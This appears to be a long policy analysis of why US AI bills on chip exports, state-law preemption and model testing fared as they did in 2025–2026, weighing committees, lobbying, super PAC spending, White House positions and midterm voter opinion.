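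House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries said in November that he would work to keep the Senate's chip provisions in the final bill, which suggests that the House version lacked them. Johnson also backed adding chip restrictions, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable. They spoke after Huang admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China. His admission made chip exports a much bigger story than in 2025.

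In early December 2026 the outcome was still undecided, and lawmakers were circulating revised versions of the chip provisions. On 3 December Marketplace reported that Steinhauser, of the Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. His group campaigns on AI safety, so his estimate may be optimistic. Darrell West of Brookings expected Trump to sign the defense bill with almost anything in it, because Trump wants the military spending.

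Negotiators on the defense bill still had to agree on total military spending and on how to respond to possible new action against Iran, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). In September, senators also sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). Basumallik and colleagues expected that supporters of preemption might try again. Each addition brings new opponents to a bill that leaders want to finish before Democrats take control of both chambers in January.

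### How much do committees and vehicles explain?

| Proposal in 2025 | Committees with the main claim | Before the final talks | FY2026 defense act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon committee on AGI | Armed Services, both chambers | In an earlier version of the bill | Included, revised |
| Limits on investment in China | Senate Banking, House Financial Services | Senate version only | Included |
| GAIN AI Act | Senate Banking, House Foreign Affairs | Senate version only | Left out |
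| Chip Security Act | Senate Banking, House Foreign Affairs | In neither version | Left out |
| Bar on state AI laws | Senate Commerce, House Energy and Commerce | In neither version | Left out |

The two proposals that started outside both the House and Senate versions were left out of the final act, even though House leaders wanted one of them, the moratorium on state laws, and could have added it during negotiations. Proposals that had entered a version did better, but GAIN had entered one and was still left out. Attaching a measure to a defense bill spares it the wait for floor time and makes a veto unlikely, but doesn't protect it from a determined opponent with influence over the negotiators. The moratorium had already failed in another must-pass bill, that summer's tax and spending bill, after surviving the Byrd Rule.

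Committees explain the early stages better. The export bills had a House committee that approved them almost unanimously, while S. 2938 depended on a Senate chair who wanted fewer rules for AI companies. That could account for much of the gap between the two kinds of bill, even if Congress had no general preference for arguments about China. But the choice of committee isn't independent of the argument. Nearly every bill about AI exports is also about China, so export bills and competition-driven bills are mostly the same bills. The exceptions, Hawley's and Gottheimer's, both stalled, but two bills are weak evidence.

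The negotiators' reasons for dropping GAIN would be the most direct evidence. The explanatory statement that Congress publishes with each defense act lists many of the provisions left out, but rarely explains why they were dropped. Interviews with the four leaders or their staff could establish whether another committee's chair objected, and whether that was before or after the White House did.

The FY2027 bill is a fairly good test of whether the must-pass process decided the outcome, since the negotiators, committees and procedure are the same as a year earlier. If the chip provisions become law this time, something other than procedure must have changed, and the likeliest causes are the Nvidia scandal and the support of both parties' leaders. If negotiators drop them again despite that support, whoever can veto provisions in the private talks probably matters more than a majority in either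 chamber.

A better way to test the committee explanation would be to send the same idea through two committees at once. Sponsors could ask Armed Services to require independent tests of any advanced model whose developer sells to the Pentagon, and ask Commerce to require the same tests of every developer. If the Pentagon version became law while the general one stayed in committee, jurisdiction would be a good explanation for the difference, although fewer companies would also oppose the narrower version. Democrats will take over every committee in 2027, but that will be a weaker test because a testing bill that advanced then could owe its progress to the election as much as to the new chairs.

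## Did lobbying and campaign money decide the outcome?

Nvidia spent nearly eight times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as in 2024, and that December negotiators dropped the GAIN AI Act, which the company had fought. This doesn't show that Nvidia's spending decided the outcome, because some of the biggest lobbying spenders in Washington wanted Congress to bar state AI laws and lost that fight in July 2025 and again in December.

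### What the companies spent on lobbying

Companies that lobby the federal government must file quarterly reports. They estimate their spending to the nearest $10,000 and list the issues they raised, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and the government jobs their lobbyists used to hold. They don't have to report which side of a bill they took, which members their lobbyists met, or how much they spent on any one bill.

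Meta spent a record $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, about 8 percent more than in 2024, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by the political reform group Issue One. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.62 million, up nearly 12 percent, and Microsoft spent $10.1 million, down 2 percent. These companies also lobby on taxes, trade, privacy and online safety, so the share spent on AI is unknown.

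The companies with the most riding on AI policy started from much smaller budgets.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About $600,000 | $640,000 | $4.95 million |
| OpenAI | About $250,000, from November | About $1.8 million | $2.99 million |
| Anthropic | $210,000 | Under $2 million | More than $3 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $950,000 | $1.8 million | More than $1.8 million |

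The 2023 figures for Nvidia and OpenAI come from subtracting later years from Issue One's running totals, and Nvidia's includes December 2022. Anthropic's figures are based on the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, which reports just over $5.1 million in spending since the company began lobbying in 2023. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large AI investments, had spent $1.49 million by August 2025, according to The American Bazaar. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that the firm's full-year budget was higher than in 2024.

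Other counts differ by up to a few million dollars. Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026) puts Anthropic's lobbying spending at $840,000 for the last quarter of 2025, while the Washington Examiner puts it at $1.1 million, probably because it adds payments to outside firms. Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube (Fortune, 2026), so a count of Google alone is lower.

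Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

### Which bills the disclosures name

Nvidia's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth quarter of 2025 lists the Chip Security Act and Senate amendment 3505, an earlier filing of the GAIN AI Act. Anthropic listed the same amendment in its *Lobbying Report* (2025) for the third quarter and the House version of the GAIN AI Act in its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the fourth. None of these three reports lists Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill (S. 2938) or a bar on state AI laws.

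The omissions from Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying report mean little, because the Senate struck the moratorium on the first day of that quarter and Hawley introduced S. 2938 on the second-to-last. The fourth-quarter report is more informative, because S. 2938 was then before the Senate and would have applied directly to Anthropic. Anthropic listed "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Governance", which is broad enough to cover the bill. But it named GAIN and a bill on federal permits, so it apparently saw no need to name S. 2938 as well.

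A search by bill name can also miss lobbying. BGR Government Affairs (2026), a lobbying firm that Nvidia hired, reported only that it advocated on "international trade in the semiconductor industry and artificial intelligence".

### Nvidia against its own customers

Nvidia's spending in 2025 varied widely from quarter to quarter, based on figures from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*, Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) and, for the last quarter, Quiver Quantitative.

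| Quarter of 2025 | Nvidia's lobbying | Events |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | Nearly $1 million | Members ask for limits on the H20 chip |
| April–June | $620,000 | Commerce requires a license for the H20; Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act |
| July–September | $1.9 million | The administration decides to allow H20 sales; Banks and Warren propose GAIN |
| October–December | $1.44 million | The Senate passes GAIN in its defense bill; negotiators drop it |

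Nvidia tripled its lobbying spending in the quarter when GAIN appeared, which suggests that it was responding to a threat. But it spent the least in the quarter when the Commerce Department restricted the H20, at a potential cost to Nvidia of $5.5 billion. Its lobbying for the whole year cost less than a thousandth of that, and when so much is at stake, lobbying spending is a poor measure of how hard a company is trying.

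Nvidia also hired lobbyists with connections to Congress. It became a BGR client on 14 August 2025 and paid the firm $120,000 in the last quarter of the year. Two of the five BGR lobbyists on the account had been senior aides to Roger Wicker, one of the defense bill's four negotiators. A third had worked on relations with Congress for the White House and the National Security Council. One of Nvidia's own lobbyists had been legislative director for McCaul, the former House Foreign Affairs chair. Such connections can get a company a meeting, but the filings don't show that anyone met Wicker or that he objected to GAIN.

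Huang went to Washington on 3 December. NOTUS reported that he met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, and he also spoke to reporters outside Speaker Johnson's office. By that week Nextgov/FCW's sources already expected negotiators to leave GAIN out, so the visit may have come too late to change anything.

GAIN would have helped some very large companies. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, both supported the act, according to Transport Topics. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, also supported it, while the Semiconductor Industry Association sided with Nvidia.

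It is therefore unclear which side spent more on this bill. Microsoft and Amazon, which were on the losing side, together spent about $13.4 million on all their lobbying in the second half of 2025, about four times Nvidia's $3.3 million. Nvidia's lobbying was much more concentrated on chips, and it probably spent the most on this one bill, but no disclosure would prove it.

### A split over state laws

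OpenAI and Google pushed for the moratorium and Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner. This was a change for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, had come to Washington a few years earlier to support broad regulation of AI, according to Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026).

Eight large technology companies spent a combined $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, according to Issue One, which says the industry pushed for the moratorium during the second quarter.

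The better-funded side lost in July and again in the defense bill that autumn. Anthropic's lobbying budget was tiny compared with Meta's or Google's, and the most influential opponents were governors, attorneys general and a few Republican senators, who could get a hearing without paying lobbyists.

The industry had more success outside Congress. Andreessen Horowitz helped shape the contents of Trump's December order against state AI laws, according to a Bloomberg report summarized by the Revolving Door Project, a group that tracks corporate influence on government. A month before Trump signed the order, the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote on X that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", and the order makes a similar argument about start-ups. But Trump and Sacks already favored limits on state laws, so the firm may have influenced the order's details more than the decision to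 issue it.

Major technology companies were still increasing their lobbying for preemption in May 2026, according to analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

### The super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. The largest one in AI, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. It runs a Republican arm, American Mission, and a Democratic arm, Think Big.

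The super PAC's money came from a few donors. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026), which summarizes Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings of 30 January 2026. Filings released on 15 April show another $25 million from the pair, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Other donors included the venture capitalists Joe Lonsdale and Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity.

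The network announced that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, but the January FEC filings show $50.8 million. The larger figure includes affiliated nonprofits, which may explain much of the difference. The group later announced commitments of $140 million. It spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and had just over $20 million left. Brockman withdrew a promised second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested, and Conway said he would not donate again.

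Its main rival, Public First, which Carson co-founded, supports stricter rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). That condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a nonprofit's other costs frees more of its unrestricted money for politics. Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, so the side that wanted more regulation outspent Leading the Future. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, raised money from tech workers and reported less than $400,000 in cash in July 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

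Meta set up its own political committees in 2025 to focus on state races, one for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. State legislators write the laws that federal preemption would override, but they have no vote in Congress, so Meta's committees can't explain much about what happened to the federal bills.

### How their candidates did

The super PACs on both sides spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

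| Race in 2026 | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Republican House primaries in Texas and North Carolina, March | Leading the Future, at least $500,000 for each candidate | All three won |
| Democratic House primary in North Carolina, March | Public First, more than $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee | Foushee won |
| Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, June | Public First, about $15 million for Alex Bores; Leading the Future, more than $8.1 million against him | Bores lost |
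| Senate race in South Carolina, November | American Mission and an allied group, $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| House race in Montana, November | American Mission, $590,428 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Flint lost |
| House race in California, November | Public First, $3 million to a committee backing Scott Wiener, a Democrat | Wiener won |

The New York primary was the most expensive fight between the two networks. Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the developers of the most advanced models, lost to Micah Lasher, whose side had much less AI money behind it. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry did not gain an opponent of regulation, though Bores's defeat is often treated as Leading the Future's biggest success.

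In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Sledge's analysis of FEC records, published five days before the vote, found that only 5 percent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Graham's race was the main exception. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. The industry's reputation may have hurt her, but Democrats won in many unlikely places that night and took control of both chambers.

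Forty-one of the 48 candidates for Congress that Leading the Future backed won, and two races were still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Public First won ten of 17. At first sight that makes Leading the Future much more effective, but the difference probably comes from the races each group chose. Suppose a group backs 40 candidates in seats they have a 98 percent chance of winning anyway and eight in toss-up races. With no effect from its money at all, it should expect about 43 winners:

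40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.5 ≈ 43

Winning candidates don't always take the positions their donors hope for, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship and publicly supported state AI regulation. Representative-elect Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails".

### Could election money have affected Congress in 2025?

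This election spending could not have directly caused the votes of 2025. Leading the Future did not exist when the Senate struck the moratorium. When negotiators dropped GAIN in December, the group had raised tens of millions of dollars, but the first primaries were still months away.

Fear of future spending could have influenced members earlier. Leading the Future copied its approach from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to help friendly candidates and defeat critics. A member in a close race might decide not to sponsor an AI bill for fear of similar spending against them, and nobody outside the member's office would know.

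The number of members willing to press for AI regulation did not fall after Bores lost in June 2026, though it should have if fear of the super PACs was strong. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it a month later, and more than 100 Democrats asked for a vote on AI safeguards in September. By October, Altman was calling AI money in politics clearly ineffective. Fear could still have kept some members quiet, but not enough of them to end the effort.

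### Blocking is easier than passing

Nvidia only had to keep the GAIN provision out of a bill, which was easier than getting preemption into one. A bill has to clear so many stages that an opponent with a strong ally at any one of them can often stop it. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". His donors want a law against state AI regulation, which would need 60 votes too.

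This explains both the GAIN result and the two preemption results without assuming that money mattered. Money may still have mattered on GAIN, because lobbying works best for someone who only has to persuade a few negotiators. *Generative Influence*, by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, makes the stronger claim that a surge of AI lobbyists has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". More than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all registered federal lobbyists, reported working on AI issues in 2025.

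The number of lobbyists is good evidence that companies care about AI policy, but weak evidence that they stopped regulation. Public Citizen counts everyone who reported an AI issue, including lobbyists who worked on data centers and self-driving cars, and some of those counted work for groups that want more regulation. Like most bills, S. 2938 probably would have stalled in 2025 even without lobbying against it. The filings show no campaign against it by name.

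### Why spending and success can go together

A company may spend heavily because a fight is close or important, so its spending can coincide with the result without causing it. Nvidia's third-quarter increase fits this explanation. A company facing near-certain defeat may also spend the most, which would make lobbying look useless even if it narrowed the loss. The technology companies that lost on the moratorium might have had even less real support among legislators without their lobbyists.

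Lobbying and the outcome can also share a cause. The White House lobbied against GAIN too, which made Nvidia's campaign more likely to succeed and may have encouraged the company to spend money on it. Nvidia might have won without spending anything, or its lobbying might have helped persuade the White House. Lobbying totals would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to tell which happened.

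Donors also tend to give to people who already agree with them. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future's Democratic arm and stresses the importance of "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". He may have held that view before the group spent anything.

Nvidia is one of the most popular stocks in Congress, according to NOTUS. Members who own it also have a personal financial reason to oppose chip controls, regardless of lobbying. Neither chamber voted on GAIN separately, so there is no roll call for comparing shareholders' votes with those of their colleagues.

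### What would show influence

The most direct evidence would be a change of position. If one of the four leaders who negotiated the FY2026 defense bill had told colleagues in October that he would accept GAIN, then dropped it after meeting Nvidia or its lobbyists, lobbying would be a good explanation. Calendars, emails and interviews with committee staff could establish the order of events, including whether the White House objected first.

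Congress could make the question easier to answer by requiring lobbyists to report, for each bill, which side they took, which offices they contacted and roughly how much they spent. Researchers could then compare members who heard from Nvidia with members who didn't but had similar records and districts.

The text of bills may reveal more about lobbying than the votes do. The Chip Security Act is the best case to examine, since Nvidia named it in its report for the last quarter of 2025 and again in its report for the first quarter of 2026 (Nvidia, 2026). Over the same period House drafters loosened the bill, and the study that Huizenga added in June 2026 resembles the review that trade groups had requested the previous summer. This looks like influence over the bill's content, but the administration also gave advice, and some of the changes made the bill more workable. Comparing the companies'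 written comments with each draft would show which changes they asked for and which came from the Commerce Department.

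## Did the White House or public opinion decide the outcome?

The White House sided with Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act, which may explain the act's defeat better than Nvidia's lobbying budget does. But President Trump also wanted Congress to bar state AI laws in 2025, and Congress refused twice. Voters may also have influenced Congress, but the November 2026 exit polls can't explain the 2025 votes because they were taken a year later, and the questions that made news were about data centers.

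### Two presidents on testing

The Biden administration wanted the government to know what the most powerful models could do before companies released them. Biden's order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests, and the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute soon afterward. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test new models before release, though companies didn't need its permission to release anything.

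Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office. His officials kept the AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had it work with companies on voluntary tests. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for CAISI to evaluate advanced models for national security risks in partnership with their developers.

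Congress passed no law on testing commercial models under Biden or Trump. A sympathetic White House wasn't enough to pass the Future of AI Innovation Act, which never got a floor vote even though Biden's officials had founded the institute it would have made permanent.

### The campaign against the GAIN AI Act

Trump's officials were open to at least one idea in the chip bills. Their AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Cotton's Chip Security Act would go much further by requiring it within 180 days. Still, the plan let Republicans support the bill without seeming to defy the president, and members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited the plan when they approved the bill in 2026.

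The White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025 Sacks was urging Senate Republicans to remove it from their defense bill, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration worried that the act would undermine its plan to sell American chips around the world and conflict with its recent deals on sales to China. Officials also argued that giving Americans first refusal would burden foreign buyers and push them toward other suppliers, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions*.

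Sacks at first failed to keep the act out of the Senate's defense bill. Wicker had included it in his package of amendments, Cotton endorsed it publicly, and the Senate passed the bill with the act in it on 9 October. Meanwhile, Warren and seven other members of Congress were asking whether Sacks had worked more than the 130 days a year that his temporary government post allowed.

Negotiators then removed the act "amid White House opposition", according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Mintz lists Wicker and Reed, two of the four negotiators, among the act's backers. If their support was firm, the resistance must have come from the House side, party leaders or the White House. But their support may not have been firm, since a chairman can add a colleague's amendment to his package as a favor and trade it away later. The order of events is therefore consistent with the White House explanation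 but does not prove it.

### The H200 decision

The negotiators' text came out on the night of 7 December 2025. The next day Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with the United States taking 25 percent.

The Commerce Department wrote the terms into a rule in January 2026. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) describes how the department, which had presumed it would deny such licenses, now reviews each application separately. A third party must test the chips in the United States before export, and Nvidia may send China no more than half as many as it sells to American customers. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, warned Congress that the sales would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization".

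The GAIN AI Act's backlog rule would have hindered this deal by requiring Nvidia to certify that no American buyer was waiting for an H200 or a comparable chip before it shipped one to China. The administration's cap on Chinese sales also gives American buyers some protection, but the Commerce Department can loosen its own rule at any time.

The department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records that Mast released and Lau and colleagues summarize. None had shipped by then, partly because Beijing was reluctant to let companies buy them. The decision had a larger effect in Congress, where it gave supporters of the chip bills a specific policy to oppose.

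### Why opposition worked better than support

Trump and senior Republicans backed adding a ban on state AI laws to the same defense bill, but MeriTalk reports that strong resistance in both parties kept it out. Within one month, the White House therefore got its way on chips but not on state laws.

Much of this difference comes from existing law, which stays in place when Congress does nothing. Export control law already lets the Commerce Department decide which chips go to China, so Trump kept that power without GAIN. But state AI laws stay in force unless Congress or a court overrides them, so Trump's December order could not replace an act of Congress.

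But a president's objection doesn't always remove a provision. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) on the Senate's defense bill "strongly" opposed limits on cutting American forces in Europe and South Korea, and objected to extending an aid program for Ukraine. Congress kept versions of all three in the final act. On 9 December the Trump administration's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) still said that the administration "strongly supports" the act.

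| Measure | White House position | Did the president need Congress to act? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on state AI laws in H.R. 1 | For | Yes | Senate struck it, July 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act | Against | No | Negotiators dropped it, December 2025 |
| Bar on state AI laws in the FY2026 defense bill | For | Yes | Negotiators never added it |
| Limits on troop cuts in Europe and South Korea | Against | No | Law, December 2025 |
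| Rules on who pays for data centers' electricity | For | Yes | Law, December 2026 |

The troop limits complicate the claim that the White House decided GAIN's fate. Members of the Armed Services committees care a great deal about where American forces are stationed, so they had reason to hold out for them. GAIN's rule on chip sales mattered less to them and belonged mainly to other committees. White House opposition was probably enough to remove a provision that the negotiators were willing to give up.

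### The FY2027 defense bill

In January 2026, the Foreign Affairs Committee took up Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act. Before the vote, Sacks endorsed a post claiming that the bill "handicaps" Trump's ability to deal with China, and Loomer warned that a Democratic House could use the new power against Trump. Their objection was mostly about who would control exports. Mast replied that Sacks was free to recommend H200 sales to China but that he advised "the opposite", and the committee approved the bill. Roll Call notes that his revised text drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration, so officials had helped write a bill that the president's adviser opposed.

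By then Sacks had twice failed to stop a chip provision at an early stage. In June, FDD Action (2026) was campaigning for the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the Remote Access Security Act, and in July senators added the AI OVERWATCH Act to their FY2027 defense bill. By the end of September, Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to press Congress to drop the chip restrictions, according to a Politico report summarized in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. The companies evidently believed the White House could still get provisions removed.

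Scrutiny of Nvidia's China sales then changed the politics. In November *The New York Times* found that the Commerce Department had approved H200 buyers with ties to blacklisted companies, and members questioned how restricted chips had reached Megaspeed. Moolenaar, Mast and Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, cited the affair in asking Congress to pass four export bills. Mint's *Jensen Huang controversy triggers fresh US push to block advanced AI chip* reports that Owen Tedford, an analyst at Beacon Research, told the *Financial Times* that the momentum had "absolutely" increased. Senators had added the provisions four months earlier, but the scrutiny brought in party leaders, including Johnson and Jeffries.

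Trump had not endorsed the provisions by early December. His officials had added language on overseas data centers to the AI OVERWATCH Act and given feedback on the MATCH Act. The Commerce Department had also acted on its own, issuing an interim rule on 16 November about Chinese developers who rent restricted chips abroad. Such action can weaken the case for a law, since members may decide the problem is already being handled. Opponents also appealed to Trump's agenda. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Tiahrt urged Republicans to support the president's program of exporting American AI instead of adding new controls.

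If the chip provisions survive, the administration's part in drafting them will make it harder to tell whether the White House or public opinion decided the outcome. Whether the White House bargained or lost would depend on whether Trump's officials had softened the law or the Senate's wording had passed over his objections. Steinhauser told Marketplace that he expected "some policy concessions", which points to a bargain.

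The same defense bill contains a clearer test of White House influence over risk provisions. Section 1524 of the House version would make the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons and measure qualities such as the degree of human involvement. The administration formally opposed it in July 2026 because such qualities are hard to define and the rules would slow new weapons, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). The Armed Services committees handle this subject, as they do the troop limits that Congress kept in 2025. If negotiators drop section 1524 too, White House opposition looks more influential than the troop limits suggest.

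### What voters said about AI

The most quoted number from the midterms comes from NBC's exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 percent of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a "major" factor. Lau and colleagues, however, describe the question as covering AI and data centers together. If so, the combined 56 percent is harder to interpret, because a voter afraid of losing a job to AI and a voter angry about an electric bill would have given the same answer.

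The exit polls are clearer about data center construction. NBC found that 76 percent of voters would oppose a new data center in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports large majorities opposed. A third poll, by Hart Research, put Democrats 21 points ahead on the issue, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). That poll covered only battleground voters, and Climate Power, a climate campaign group with an interest in the result, publicized it.

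Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers and sided against the industry on all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Such measures tend to appear where residents have already organized against a project, so the results overstate national opposition. Even in Wisconsin, where a Marquette poll found strong opposition to data centers, voters ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

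We can infer little from these numbers about public opinion on the bills. A person can oppose a data center near their home and have no view on whether Nvidia should sell H200s to Tencent or whether the Energy Department should test models. The results of a poll on preemption would depend heavily on its wording, because many people might oppose stopping their own state from enforcing its AI laws and also favor a single national standard, which was roughly Cantwell's position in July 2025.

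Public opinion could still have mattered in 2025 because senators anticipated what voters would dislike. When Blackburn withdrew from her deal with Cruz, she cited the need to protect children and performers, and a vote against protecting them would have been easy to use in an attack ad. The best evidence of that pressure is the opposition of governors and attorneys general, who also answer to voters. Few voters would have noticed whether a defense bill included a rule on chip backlogs, so negotiators could drop GAIN with little political risk.

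Data centers gave members of Congress a much more visible subject. On 3 December 2026, a month after the election, Trump signed a law to speed up permits for energy projects. It also directs federal regulators to make new data centers plan either to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The White House presented the law as an answer to voters' worries about costs. Democrats helped write it, and companies got faster permits. Because the president, voters and industry all got something, we can't tell from the law which of them mattered most.

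### What the 2026 elections change

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in January 2027. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits voter anger over data centers with helping them win. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms.

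The new Democratic majorities can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but they will need four Republican senators to end debate in the Senate. If everyone votes, overriding a Trump veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump's position will therefore matter more for risk bills than it did in 2025, when few of them got far enough for him to block.

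The committees will change more. By seniority, Cantwell would take over Senate Commerce, where S. 2938 stalled, and Warren would take over Banking, which handles chip exports. Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, introduced a bill in December 2025 to ban sales of H200s and other advanced chips to China. Members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Nathaniel Moran.

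The rival explanations lead to different expectations for the new Congress.

| If this matters most | Mandatory testing | Bar on state AI laws | Chip limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House | Becomes law only in a form Trump accepts | Fails without Democratic votes, whatever Trump wants | Become law if he accepts them or needs the bill they are in |
| Public opinion | Waits behind rules on data centers and children | Loses support, since voters want more local control | Slow down as coverage of Nvidia fades |
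| Committee chairs | Gets a markup in Senate Commerce | Gets no markup on its own | Advance in both chambers |
| Lobbying | Stalls, or passes with duties the largest companies can live with | Returns as the price of federal rules | Pass with more waivers and exceptions |

After the elections, Democrats will hold 30 governorships and full control of six more state governments. Companies can therefore expect more state AI laws and will be even more eager for a single federal standard that preempts them, but Democrats in Congress will have less reason to offer one.

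A veto of a testing bill would be the clearest evidence that the White House decided the outcome. A testing bill that passed the House and died in the Senate would be harder to interpret, because Republican senators might be following Trump, agreeing with the companies or voting as they would have anyway. If Cantwell's committee never takes up such a bill, Republican control of the committees can't be the obstacle, and Democrats will have to explain why an issue that helped them win didn't lead to a vote.
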